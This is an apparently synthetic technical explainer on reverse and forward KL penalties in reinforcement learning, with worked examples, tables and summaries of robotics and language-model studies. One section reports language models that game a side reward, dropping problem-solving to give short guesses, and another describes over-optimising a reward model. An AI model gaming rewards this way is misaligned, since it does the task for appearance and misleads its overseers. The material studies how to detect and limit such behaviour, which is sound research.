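# Reverse and forward KL penalties to a reference policy in reinforcement learning

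## Policies, demonstrations and the KL penalty

Reinforcement learning trains a decision-making system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards actions that earned more reward. Often the system has first learned to imitate recordings of a person or another program doing the task, and engineers then use reinforcement learning to try to improve on the imitation. To keep the improved version from drifting too far from the original, they subtract a penalty from the reward, usually a Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. The divergence has two directions, which give different numbers and affect training differently. Engineers use such penalties for both simulated robots and large language models.

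*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on training language models, introduces the basic vocabulary with the example of a thermostat. The state is the room's temperature, and the actions are turning the heater on or off. The reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. A policy, written π, assigns a probability to each action in each state. The return is the sum of rewards over an episode, often with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. For a language model, the state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the policy is the model itself.

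### Why imitation alone and reward alone fall short

Behaviour cloning is the simplest way to turn demonstrations into a policy. It adjusts the policy to make the demonstrator's recorded actions as probable as possible in the states where they were chosen, without using a reward. Formally, it minimises the average of −log π(a|s) over the recorded state-action pairs.

A well-known weakness of the method is that a small error can lead the policy into a situation that no demonstration covers. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a robot that closes its hand slightly out of place when grasping an object. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that a cloned policy that errs with probability ε in the demonstrator's states can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps. The bound grows with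 T² because one early error may lead to mistakes at every later step. If ε is 0.001 and T is 100, the policy would make 0.1 mistakes on average in the demonstrator's states, but could make 10 in the worst case.

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) proved that cloning with the logarithmic loss above can avoid the quadratic growth when the demonstrator is deterministic, the same policy applies at every step, and the class of policies under training contains the demonstrator's. In its tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer episodes did not widen the gap to the demonstrator once rewards were put on a common scale. But for continuous actions such as motor commands, *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) constructed problems in which the error of any smooth, deterministic imitator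 grows exponentially with the length of the task, even though small disturbances to the system die out by themselves. Adding the same random noise in every state does not help. More elaborate policies, such as ones that commit to several actions at a time, can avoid this exponential growth, and so can demonstrations that are spread widely enough.

The two results are compatible because guarantees of the first kind require the clone to match the demonstrator's exact action with high probability. That is a reasonable requirement for tokens, but it is practically impossible to meet when the action is a real-valued torque. Unfamiliar states are therefore a bigger problem for robot policies than for language models, at least in theory.

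Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) point out in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* that expert demonstrations are costly and usually few, so cloning alone seldom yields a good policy in a complex environment. The policy therefore has to keep learning by acting in the environment.

Training on reward alone also has problems. Rudner and colleagues note that many modern algorithms need millions of interactions with the environment, which rules them out for many tasks that engineers cannot simulate. The reward may also poorly represent what the designers want. Language-model training often relies on a reward model, a second network that predicts which answers people would prefer, and a policy can get higher scores from this network without giving better answers. Lambert lists the symptoms of such over-optimisation: repeated text, sudden switches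 of language, and easy-to-follow mathematical reasoning that reaches a wildly wrong answer.

In principle, penalising distance from the cloned policy addresses both problems. Exploration starts near competent behaviour, and a policy optimising a flawed reward is penalised whenever it departs from what the demonstrator did.

### The two divergences

Fix one state. Let π be the learner, the policy that reinforcement learning is changing, and π0 the reference policy, which stays put. The two divergences are:

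Reverse KL: KL(π || π0) = Σ π(a) log [π(a) / π0(a)]

Forward KL: KL(π0 || π) = Σ π0(a) log [π0(a) / π(a)]

Each sum runs over all actions. Both quantities are zero when the policies agree and positive otherwise, and their unit is the nat when the logarithms are natural. Reverse KL weights each action by its probability under the learner, while forward KL uses its probability under the reference policy. Estimating them from samples therefore requires actions from the learner for reverse KL and from the reference policy for forward KL, as *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) stresses.

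Suppose there are two actions. The learner chooses them with probabilities (0.8, 0.2) and the reference with (0.5, 0.5). Then

reverse KL = 0.8 log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.5) = 0.376 − 0.183 = 0.193 nats

forward KL = 0.5 log(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.2) = −0.235 + 0.458 = 0.223 nats

The gap is small here, and it widens as the learner grows more certain. So does the gap between the gradients, which are what training actually uses. Most policies over a finite set of actions compute a score, or logit, for each action and convert the scores into probabilities with the softmax function. For such policies Amos (2026), in *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions*, gives both gradients with respect to the logits. For forward KL the gradient is simply π − π0. For reverse KL, each action's entry is π(a) times the amount by which that action's log-ratio, log[π(a)/π0(a)],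 exceeds the learner's average log-ratio. Applied to the example, with the reference still at (0.5, 0.5), the formulas give:

| Learner | Reverse KL | Forward KL | Reverse gradient (size per logit) | Forward gradient (size per logit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.2) | 0.193 | 0.223 | 0.222 | 0.300 |
| (0.99, 0.01) | 0.637 | 1.614 | 0.045 | 0.490 |
| (0.999, 0.001) | 0.685 | 2.761 | 0.007 | 0.499 |

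Reverse KL cannot exceed log 2, or 0.693 nats, against this reference, and its gradient with respect to the logits shrinks toward zero as the learner becomes nearly deterministic. Forward KL grows without limit, and its gradient stays large. The reverse penalty therefore does little to bring back one of the reference policy's actions once the learner has almost stopped taking it.

### The penalised objective

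The standard objective puts the reverse divergence inside the return:

J(π) = E [ Σ γᵗ ( r(sₜ, aₜ) − β KL(π(·|sₜ) || π0(·|sₜ)) ) ]

The sum runs over time steps t, and the average E is over episodes that the learner itself generates. The penalty coefficient β sets the price of one nat in units of reward. (Rudner and colleagues, like many who work on robots, write α for it.)

Suppose the task lasts a single step, and the first action in the example gives a reward of 1 and the second gives 0. At β = 0.1, the learner (0.8, 0.2) scores 0.8 − 0.019 = 0.781, and the more committed learner (0.99, 0.01) scores higher, at 0.926. At β = 1, the first learner scores 0.607 and the second only 0.353. The second learner would then do better by copying the reference, which scores 0.5 because it incurs no penalty. The best policy at each β has an exact formula, which reweights the reference by exponentiated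 reward.

In longer tasks, an action loses value both for diverging from the clone immediately and for leading to states where the learner will have to diverge later, because the penalty is part of the return. The penalty is computed in the states the learner visits, which may include states the demonstrator never saw and where the clone's predictions are worthless.

For language models, one can apply the penalty to each token or to a whole answer treated as one action. Without discounting, the total penalty is the same on average either way, because the log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens.

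If the reference policy gives each of K actions probability 1/K, then KL(π || π0) = log K − H(π), where H(π) = −Σ π(a) log π(a) is the learner's entropy, a measure of how random its choices are. Since log K is constant, subtracting β times the divergence has the same effect as adding β times the entropy. This is entropy regularisation, the principle behind Soft Actor-Critic, a widely used algorithm for continuous control. The learner in the example has an entropy of log 2 − 0.193 = 0.500 nats. A uniform reference favours exploration everywhere, whereas Rudner and colleagues observe that a cloned reference discourages it where the clone is confident and permits it where the clone is unsure. The results therefore depend heavily on whether the clone is confident in the right places.

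### What "reverse" and "forward" refer to

The names "forward KL" and "reverse KL" come from variational inference, a branch of statistics that approximates a complicated, fixed distribution p with a simpler distribution q, which the optimiser changes. Forward KL is KL(p ‖ q), and reverse KL is KL(q ‖ p). In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the reference policy is p and the learner is q. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) follows this usage and writes out both penalised objectives for language models side by side.

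A second pair of names, zero-forcing and zero-avoiding, describes how the two directions treat zero probabilities. Reverse KL is infinite if the learner gives any probability to an action to which the reference gives none, so the learner's probability must be zero too. Minka (2005), in *Divergence measures and message passing*, therefore calls this direction zero-forcing, and also exclusive, since it can leave out parts of the target distribution p. Forward KL is infinite in the opposite case, when the learner gives zero probability to an action to which the reference gives some. *An Introduction to Variational Inference* (2021) calls it zero-avoiding, and Minka calls it inclusive. *Greedification Operators for Policy Optimization* (2021) offers a mnemonic: forward goes with the full support of the target (the set of actions to which it gives non-zero probability), while reverse can restrict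 it.

Not everyone follows this usage. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, define the two directions in the usual way and correctly describe forward KL as encouraging the learner to cover the reference policy's support, but then label it "zero-forcing". They also contrast zero-forcing with mode-seeking, the tendency to settle on one peak of a distribution, although Minka places both at the same end of the scale. The letters p and q don't reliably identify the direction either, because *Greedification Operators for Policy Optimization* uses q for the target and p for the policy. Whichever letters are used, the divergence is reverse if the distribution being trained comes first in the brackets.

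### A cloning loss is a forward KL penalty

Some methods keep the learner near the demonstrations without any explicit divergence. They add the behaviour-cloning loss to the reward objective and train on both at once. This amounts to a forward KL penalty. Write πD for the demonstrator's own policy. In any given state,

−E[log π(a)] = KL(πD || π) + H(πD)

where the average is over the demonstrator's actions. The left side is the cloning loss. The last term is the demonstrator's entropy, which does not depend on the learner, so it drops out of every gradient. If the demonstrator in the two-action example chooses (0.5, 0.5), the learner's cloning loss is 0.916 nats, of which 0.693 is entropy that no training can remove and 0.223 is the forward KL computed above. Lambert gives the same derivation for supervised fine-tuning, the language-model trainer's name for behaviour cloning on example answers.

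The cloning loss resembles the standard penalty, but they differ in more than the direction of the KL divergence. The cloning loss uses the recorded actions to compare the learner with the demonstrator, and only in recorded states. The standard penalty compares the learner with a fitted clone, including the clone's errors, in whatever states the learner reaches. In states outside the demonstrations, the cloning loss therefore has no direct effect on the learner, while the standard penalty may pull it towards bad actions.

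A designer can use both penalties. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, whose training recipe became the template for ChatGPT-style systems, with a reverse KL penalty to a fixed reference policy. It also added a term rewarding high probability on ordinary pretraining text, to repair drops in performance on standard language benchmarks. By the identity above, this term is a forward KL penalty towards the distribution of the pretraining text.

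### A fixed reference is not a trust region

Reinforcement learning also uses KL terms to impose a trust region, which limits how far a single update may move the policy from the version just before it. Amos writes the penalty form of such a step as minimising a loss plus a multiple of KL(new policy || current policy). This has almost the same form as the penalised objective, except that the reference policy changes after each update, when the new policy becomes the current one.

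*Behavior Priors for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* points out that a trust region, which limits how far each update moves the policy, need not restrict where training ends up. Suppose a policy over two actions starts at (0.5, 0.5), and each update raises the probability of the first action by one percentage point. No update moves the policy more than 0.004 nats from its previous version, but after 49 updates it is at (0.99, 0.01), 0.637 nats from where it started. A KL penalty to the fixed starting policy would have applied to that whole distance.

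Language-model training often uses both a limit on each update and a KL penalty to the starting model. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm, limits updates by removing the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set ratio within one batch of data. Lambert notes that many runs take only one gradient step per batch, so PPO's limit never takes effect and the KL penalty restrains the policy instead. However, DAPO takes 16 steps per batch, and the open Tülu 3 recipe uses four update iterations for its smaller models, though only one for its largest. The two constraints are not always distinct, since Zhang and colleagues allow the reference to be either the previous policy or a fixed supervised model, and in their own training scheme they replace the reference periodically.

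### From control theory to language models

The KL-penalised objective predates its use with demonstrations. *Behavior Priors for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* takes it from work on control by Todorov (2007), Kappen et al. (2012) and Rawlik et al. (2013). One later line of research used a uniform reference policy, which gives entropy regularisation, and another updated the reference during training, which gives trust regions. *Behavior Priors* belongs to a third line, in which the reference encodes knowledge about how to behave, such as movement patterns common to many tasks.

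In robot learning, that knowledge came from recorded behaviour. Rudner and colleagues write that algorithms of this family, including BRAC, ABM and AWAC, learned from far fewer interactions and solved environments that standard deep reinforcement learning had not.

Lambert traces the penalty in language modelling to dialogue agents that predate the popularity of large models. It then quickly became a core technique for fine-tuning pretrained models. The reference is most often the instruction-tuned model, which was itself trained by behavioural cloning on example answers. Developers have since applied the penalty to reasoning models, whose reward comes from an automatic check of the answer. According to Lambert, as of 2026 most implementations of reinforcement learning from human feedback still penalise the KL divergence from the current policy to a reference, measured on text that the current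 policy generates.

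## What each direction does when the learner cannot copy the reference exactly

Both divergences are zero when the learner equals the reference policy, so the choice between them matters most when the learner cannot match it. Robot policies often cannot, because many output a single Gaussian over actions in each state, a bell curve with one mean and one variance, while the demonstrations may contain two or more distinct ways of doing the same thing. Such a learner must either drop some of the demonstrators' actions or take actions they never took, depending on the direction of the KL divergence.

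### One Gaussian and two ways past an obstacle

The standard illustration comes from *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019). A racing driver sometimes passes an obstacle on the left and sometimes on the right. A Gaussian policy with fixed variance cloned from this driver averages the two routes and drives into the obstacle.

In a numerical example, the action is a steering command, where −1 is left, 0 is straight ahead and 1 is right. The reference policy is an equal mixture of two Gaussians with means −1 and 1, each with standard deviation 0.1. Fewer than one in a million of its actions fall between −0.5 and 0.5. The learner is a single Gaussian whose mean and variance can both be adjusted.

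Forward KL averages log(π0/π) over the reference policy's actions. Half of those actions lie near −1 and half near 1, so the penalty is large unless the learner has reasonable density in both places. The Gaussian that minimises this divergence, at 1.61 nats, has the same mean and variance as the reference. The mean is 0, and the variance is 0.1² + 1² = 1.01, which is the spread within each mode plus the squared distance from the modes to the centre. The learner's most likely action is then to drive straight at the obstacle, and 38% of its actions fall within 0.5 of that action. Only 19% fall within 0.2 of either mode, compared with 95% for the reference.

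Reverse KL averages log(π/π0) over the learner's actions. If the learner is N(1, 0.1²), it almost never steers left, so actions in the missing left mode contribute almost nothing to the average. At the actions it takes, its density is twice the reference policy's, because the reference puts half its probability on the left. The log-ratio is therefore log 2, which makes the divergence about 0.69 nats. N(−1, 0.1²) gives the same divergence.

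| Learner | Forward KL (nats) | Reverse KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| N(0, 1.01), spread over both modes and the gap | 1.61 | 18.2 |
| N(1, 0.1²), on one mode | 99.3 | 0.69 |

Reverse KL rules out the broad learner, for which it is 18 nats, because many of that learner's actions have almost no density under the reference. At action 0, the log-ratio is nearly 48 nats. Forward KL rules out the one-sided learner, for which it is 99 nats, because half of the reference policy's actions lie 20 standard deviations from the learner's mean and each contributes about 199 nats.

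Researchers call forward KL's behaviour mode-covering (or mass-covering) and reverse KL's mode-seeking. Ke and colleagues argue that mode-seeking is safer, since a driver who always goes left still gets past the obstacle. In their experiments, on both one-step and longer tasks, imitators trained with reverse KL settled on one of the demonstrator's modes, while those trained with forward KL averaged between them. The drawback of mode-seeking is that the learner loses the other mode entirely, which matters if the road on the left is later closed.

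A learner with fixed variance still averages the modes. With the standard deviation held at 0.1, forward KL is lower for a learner aimed straight at the obstacle (49 nats) than for one centered on either mode (99 nats). For a Gaussian of fixed width, the cloning loss equals the mean squared error up to constants, so ordinary regression also averages them. *Diffusion-2BC* (2026), a study of autonomous driving, describes regression as poorly suited to recordings in which similar observations allow several valid actions.

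### Settling in the worse mode

Suppose now that 90% of the demonstrations pass on the right and 10% on the left. If the learner covers only one mode, its reverse KL is minus the logarithm of that mode's share, which is 0.11 nats for the right-hand mode and 2.30 for the left. The right-hand mode is better, but a learner that starts near the left-hand mode stays there under gradient descent. Gradient descent takes small downhill steps, and to reach the right-hand mode the learner's mean would have to pass through 0, where the reverse KL is above 16 nats whatever the variance. Forward KL avoids this problem in this example because its only minimum is a broad Gaussian with mean 0.8 and variance 0.37.

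The same problem occurs when the target comes from a reward. *Greedification Operators for Policy Optimization* examines a one-step task with reward peaks of height 1 at action −0.5 and height 1.5 at action 0.5. The learner is again a single Gaussian, and its target is proportional to exp(reward/temperature). With a uniform reference policy, this is also the target of the KL-penalised objective, and the temperature corresponds to β. Plotted over the learner's mean and standard deviation, reverse KL has two separate valleys and forward KL has one. Raising the temperature flattens the target and makes the ridge between the valleys less steep. At high enough temperatures, even the reverse KL optimum moves to the middle, because concentrating on one peak would reduce entropy too much.

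The same work also tested a two-state task, with 1,000 starting points for training at each temperature. The forward KL runs reliably reached their optimum, but it earned less reward than the reverse KL solutions because the policies stayed more random. Some reverse KL runs at temperature zero ended at poor policies. This problem got worse when the researchers estimated the gradient from sampled actions, as any high-dimensional task requires. With 10 samples per update, and even with 500, reverse KL runs ended in poor minima that the exact gradient had avoided.

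More randomness helped in a maze with a nearby exit worth 1,000 points and a distant one worth 100,000. Over 30 runs, the forward KL learners explored more, and their results depended somewhat less on the temperature. So forward KL is easier to optimise and takes longer to concentrate the policy on particular actions, while reverse KL can reach a better policy if training starts from a good initial policy.

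### Experiments on mixed recordings

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy using only a fixed set of recordings. The learner has to stay near the recorded behaviour because its estimates of future reward are unreliable for actions outside the recordings. If several policies produced the recordings, one state may have several clusters of actions, and the direction of the penalty should matter.

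Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *TD3 with Reverse KL Regularizer for Offline Reinforcement Learning from Mixed Datasets*, tested this on D4RL, a public collection of recordings from simulated robots. For each of three robots, they merged recordings of random behaviour with recordings of better policies, which gave nine mixed datasets. They compared their method, TD3+RKL, with plain cloning and three earlier methods. Scores are averages, scaled so that random behaviour gets about 0 and an expert about 100.

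| Method | What keeps the learner near the data | 12 standard datasets | 9 mixed datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | Cloning loss only, no reward | 43.3 | 28.6 |
| BRAC | Reverse KL | 11.4 | 12.9 |
| CDC | Forward KL | 55.2 | 31.2 |
| TD3+BC | Mean squared error | 62.9 | 49.4 |
| TD3+RKL | A loss derived from reverse KL, weighted by state | 66.2 | 62.0 |

Cai and colleagues credit the mode-seeking property of reverse KL for their method's lead, but BRAC, the only method in the table that penalises reverse KL itself, came last. They argue that this is because reverse KL includes the learner's negative entropy, so minimising it pushes a stochastic policy like BRAC's towards randomness, which is harmful when the learner cannot test unfamiliar actions. Their method, TD3+RKL, avoids this by learning a deterministic policy.

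The result for TD3+RKL is weak evidence for reverse KL in any case, because several simplifications separate its loss from the divergence. The final form is

(μ − a)² − α(μ − (a₁ + a₂)/2)²

Here μ is the learner's action, a is the recorded action, and a₁ and a₂ are two actions drawn at random from the dataset. The first term pulls the learner towards recorded actions, and the second pushes it away from points midway between them. The experiments used α = 1. At that value the μ² terms cancel, and the average loss in a state becomes

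−2μ × (mean recorded action in this state − mean action in the dataset) + constant

This loss is linear in μ, so it has no minimum at either mode. In the driving example, the mean action at the obstacle is 0. If the mean over the whole dataset is also 0, the loss is flat and does not steer the learner around the obstacle. TD3+RKL also weakens the loss in states where the recorded actions vary widely, which gives the reward more influence there. That could account for much of its lead over TD3+BC, but the comparisons do not separate the effects of the two changes.

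Cetin, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2024), in *Simple Ingredients for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found that averaging over modes can help. They built a testbed, MOOD, from four simulated bodies and 15 tasks such as standing, walking and running. For each body, they pooled recordings of agents trained for different tasks, then scored the learner on a single task. The extra data lowered the scores of standard algorithms. Summed over the four bodies, IQL's score fell from 360 to 285, AWAC's from 356 to 276, and TD3+BC's from 327 to 276.

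All three algorithms fit a Gaussian policy with a forward KL loss, and plots for AWAC showed the averaging problem, with the policy's mean far from the peak of its target. To fix this, Cetin and colleagues trained a detailed model of the recorded behaviour and used reverse KL to keep the learner close to it, which severely reduced performance. Using forward KL instead gave about the same results as TD3+BC. They also replaced AWAC's Gaussian with more flexible policies, including a mixture of five Gaussians. These policies had beaten the Gaussian when the learner could interact with the environment. With recorded data, however, learning slowed and final performance collapsed, even when the recordings came from a single task.

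Their explanation is that the reverse KL learners fit some part of the recorded behaviour early on, probably a poor part, and then stop improving on reward. A Gaussian stretched across several modes avoids fitting one part too early. To test this, they blurred the behaviour model by fixing the standard deviation of its components at 0.2 or 0.5. The blurred models predicted the recorded actions less well, yet the reverse KL learners scored higher with them.

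The driving example suggests why blurring has this effect. If each mode of the reference has a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 0.1, reverse KL is about 0.23 nats for a broad learner, N(0, 1), and 0.63 nats for a learner that matches one mode, so reverse KL now selects the broad learner too. Reverse KL is mode-seeking only when the gap between the modes is large compared with the width of each mode.

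However, the averaging was not the main reason the scores fell. When Cetin and colleagues enlarged the networks but kept the Gaussian policies and the forward KL losses, the scores on the pooled data rose to 373 for IQL, 356 for AWAC and 370 for TD3+BC, roughly equal to or above the small networks' scores on single-task data.

Later researchers have still chosen reverse KL because it is mode-seeking. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) first fits a diffusion model, a flexible generator of actions, to the recordings, then uses reverse KL to keep a simple Gaussian policy close to that model. The paper rejects forward KL because it is mode-covering, but notes that reverse KL is harder to optimise.

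### When the learner can match the reference

Giving the learner one more mode can reverse the comparison. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) simulated a target with an old mode, representing existing skills, and a new mode, representing a new task. The learner began on the old mode, and training pulled it towards the new one. They measured how much of its overlap with the old mode the learner had lost when its overlap with the new mode had risen by 0.9, where 1 is complete overlap.

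With a single Gaussian, the loss was 0.64 under forward KL and 0.70 under reverse KL, consistent with the usual intuition that forward KL preserves more because it is mode-covering. With a mixture of two Gaussians, the loss was 0.12 under forward KL, while reverse KL left the old mode largely intact. A single Gaussian can reach the new mode only by abandoning the old one or stretching away from it. With two Gaussians, reverse KL training can move one and leave the other in place. The forward KL samples in this simulation came only from the new mode, so training shifted probability from the old mode to the new one.

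If the learner can represent the reference exactly, both divergences reach their minimum of zero when it matches the reference. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, compare the two directions in two pairs of simulations. In one pair, they fit a single Gaussian to a target with several modes, and reverse KL settles on one mode while forward KL spreads out, as in the driving example. In the other, they fit a categorical distribution, which has a separate adjustable probability for each action, and both directions end close to the whole target. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) likewise limits the usual labels for the two directions to "certain parametrized cases".

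Reinforcement learning experiments fit this pattern. *Greedification Operators for Policy Optimization* found no significant difference between the directions for softmax policies over discrete actions, which can give probability to several separate actions. On standard continuous-control benchmarks, it found only minimal differences even with Gaussian policies. It suggests that the target there mostly has a single peak, which a Gaussian can match reasonably well.

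Training may miss some modes even when the learner can represent them all. *A theoretical perspective on mode collapse in variational inference* (Soletskyi, Gabrié and Loureiro, 2024) analyses gradient descent on reverse KL for mixtures of Gaussians and identifies two ways of losing a mode. Several of the learner's components can move to the same mode, or the weight of one component can shrink to zero.

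*Annealing in variational inference mitigates mode collapse* (Fogliani, Loureiro and Gabrié, 2026) gives an example in 512 dimensions. The target has two modes, with shares of 80% and 20%, and the learner has two Gaussian components, enough to cover both. Both components ended on the same mode, even when they started wide enough to overlap the whole target, because they narrowed quickly. Training first on a flattened version of the target and sharpening it gradually prevented this collapse, but sharpening too fast brought it back. The same pattern appeared in a normalising flow, a type of neural network.

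A flexible policy also needs data that show more than one option. *Diffusion-2BC* reports that a basic diffusion policy could express both left and right turns but drove inconsistently in complex city traffic. *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies* (2026) finds that cloned diffusion policies often concentrate on one mode per observation, and traces this to the recordings. A standard dataset contains one action for each history of observations, so if the demonstrator turned right at a given moment, the data don't show that they might also have turned left. The paper's remedy is to record several alternative actions from the same point. Without such data, the reference policy may lack the second mode, and neither direction of KL can restore it.

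Language models sample each token from a softmax over the whole vocabulary and can represent many different answers to one question. The single-Gaussian argument therefore does not explain why they lose diversity under a reverse KL penalty. GX-Chen and colleagues attribute much of the lost diversity to the target distribution that the penalised objective defines.

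## Why the penalty usually runs in the reverse direction

Most developers use reverse KL even for language models, where the argument about single Gaussians does not apply. One reason is that it limits how often the learner does things the reference policy would almost never do. It is also easier to estimate, because training already produces the samples it needs, and it gives a simple formula for the best policy.

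### A limit on what the reference would not do

Consider an event, meaning any set of actions or of whole answers, such as all answers that include a command to delete files. Let q be its probability under the reference policy and p its probability under the learner. Then

KL(π || π0) ≥ p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

This follows from the data-processing inequality, by which merging outcomes cannot increase the KL divergence between two distributions. If we merge all outcomes into two, according to whether the event happens, the learner's distribution becomes (p, 1 − p) and the reference policy's becomes (q, 1 − q). The right-hand side is the divergence between these two distributions.

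Merging the actions into two groups discards only the differences within each group. Suppose the reference chooses among three actions with probabilities (0.90, 0.08, 0.02), and the event is choosing one of the last two, so q = 0.1. A learner with probabilities (0.60, 0.32, 0.08) has p = 0.4 and makes both rare actions four times as likely. Its reverse KL is 0.311 nats, which equals the bound. A learner with (0.60, 0.08, 0.32) has the same p but favours the rarest action, and its reverse KL is 0.644 nats. The bound is therefore the smallest reverse KL at which the learner can reach a given p.

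Forward KL obeys the same inequality with p and q exchanged. For an event that the reference produces once in a million times, the two bounds allow:

| Divergence | Largest p under reverse KL | Largest p under forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 nats | 0.16% | 1.0% |
| 0.1 nats | 1.2% | 9.5% |
| 1 nat | 9.5% | 63% |
| 10 nats | 76% | 99.995% |

When q is tiny, the forward bound is almost exactly −log(1 − p), so it makes no practical difference whether the reference does something once in a million times or never. Even if the reference never does it (q = 0), a forward KL of 1 nat allows the learner to do it up to 63% of the time. Reverse KL is infinite when q = 0 unless p is also 0, so any finite reverse KL rules the event out.

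That guarantee is weaker in practice because softmax and Gaussian policies give every action some probability, and when the reference probability q is positive, the reverse KL limit on the policy's probability tightens only slowly as q falls. An event with a probability of one in a trillion under the reference can still reach 4.3% under the policy at a reverse KL of 1 nat.

The length of an answer also matters, because if the event can occur anywhere in it, the relevant divergence is the total over all tokens. An average of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over 1,000 tokens, which is enough to raise the probability of a kind of answer from one in a million to three in four.

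A penalty also discourages divergence without setting a limit on it. If the learner always does something that the reference policy does one time in a million, the penalty is log(1,000,000) = 13.8 nats, or 0.14 units of reward at β = 0.01. If the event earns an extra reward of 1, the learner still gains by doing it every time. Finally, q is the reference policy's probability, which may differ from the demonstrator's.

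### How each direction registers a new behaviour

Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, measured how much the forward and reverse KL each increase when a policy learns a new behaviour. Their reference policy is a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The changed policy keeps 95% of its probability on that Gaussian and puts the other 5% on a second one of the same width, centred a distance Δ away. At Δ = 6, they estimated a forward KL of 0.0505 nats and a reverse KL of 0.704 nats from 2,048 samples.

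Moving the new mode further away barely changes the forward figure. The changed policy has at least 95% of the reference policy's density everywhere, so log(π0/π) never exceeds −log(0.95) = 0.051. The reference policy's samples hardly ever land on the new mode, so they carry no information about how far away it is. Samples from the changed policy do land on it, and there the log-ratio grows with the squared distance. For a new mode of weight ε, Li and colleagues approximate reverse KL as

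ε (log ε + Δ²/2 − 1)

With ε = 0.05, this gives 2.3 nats at a distance of 10 and 9.8 nats at a distance of 20.

Harmless changes can also make a new mode hard to detect with forward KL. If the main Gaussian shifts by half a standard deviation, both divergences are 0.12 nats. Adding the new mode at Δ = 6 raises forward KL to 0.17 and reverse KL to 0.82.

The same study compared the two directions on language models trained with a reward for correct answers plus a side reward, such as one for answers under 200 tokens. In most of these runs, the model learned to collect the side reward and stopped solving the problems. With the brevity reward, it often ended up giving only a guess of about nine tokens.

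To find out which reward invites such shortcuts, Li and colleagues trained a separate copy of the model on each reward alone for 300 steps. They used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common algorithm that samples several answers to each prompt and scores each one against the group's average. They then measured each copy's divergence from the starting model. The results for mathematics, in nats per token, were:

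| Model and side reward | Reverse KL, side reward | Reverse KL, correctness | Forward KL, side reward | Forward KL, correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, short answers | 3.47 | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, negative answers | 4.25 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3-4B, short answers | 4.18 | 1.01 | 0.15 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3-4B, negative answers | 1.46 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.42 |

Reverse KL was higher for the side reward in every case. Forward KL did not differ between the two rewards in one case and ranked them in the wrong order in another. On programming tasks, both directions ranked the rewards correctly, with ratios of 12 to 21 for reverse KL and 5 to 13 for forward KL.

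Both the direction of the KL and the division by length contribute to this result. The smaller model trained for brevity writes nine tokens per answer and has moved about 31 nats over those tokens. The copy trained for correctness writes hundreds of tokens, and even at 200 tokens its total would be 58 nats. A penalty on the whole answer would therefore be larger for learning to solve the problems than for learning the shortcut.

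Detecting a shortcut is also easier than preventing one. When Li and colleagues added a KL penalty with β = 0.01 to training that rewarded correctness and brevity, accuracy still fell to 38–44% of the level reached by rewarding correctness alone, the same range as without the penalty. With β = 1, the model hardly learned.

### Samples from the learner

Reinforcement learning already samples actions from the learner, so to estimate reverse KL the trainer only has to compute the probability that the reference policy gives each one. Forward KL needs actions sampled from the reference policy, which training does not otherwise produce. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) accordingly analyses its estimators of reverse KL on samples from the learner and its estimators of forward KL on samples from the reference.

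A trainer can still estimate forward KL from the learner's samples by using importance weighting, which multiplies each sample's term by π0(a)/π(a). This works badly when the learner has almost stopped taking an action, which is when forward KL matters most. Take a reference of (0.5, 0.5) and a learner of (0.999, 0.001), for which the forward KL is 2.76 nats. Each sample of the common action contributes −0.35 to the estimate, and each sample of the rare one contributes 3,107. In 100 samples, there is a 90% chance that the rare action never appears. The estimate is then −0.35 nats, even though KL divergence can't be negative. The same 100 samples give a reverse KL estimate of 0.692 nats, close to the true 0.685.

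The sampling argument is strong for whole answers, but trainers can avoid the problem in several ways. They can sample from a fixed reference once, before training, and reuse those samples throughout. The cloning loss reuses demonstrations in this way, and the pretraining term in InstructGPT reuses ordinary text.

For a single token, the trainer can compute the KL in either direction without sampling. A language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, so the trainer can sum over all of them, though this takes extra memory. Computing forward KL this way on the learner's own texts mixes the two approaches, because the reference policy weights the possible next tokens but the learner writes the text that precedes them. The resulting penalty accounts for a continuation that the learner has dropped at a point it still reaches, but not for what the reference policy would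 have written after that continuation. Forward KL between whole answers accounts for both, because it averages over complete answers from the reference policy.

*TMPO* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a method for training image generators, computes a forward KL from the learner's samples in another way. It draws 27 images for a prompt and turns their rewards into a target distribution over those 27. The forward KL from that target to the learner's relative probabilities for the same images is an exact sum. The target comes from the reward, not from a reference policy, and the sum cannot include any kind of image missing from the 27 samples.

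### A simple formula for the optimum

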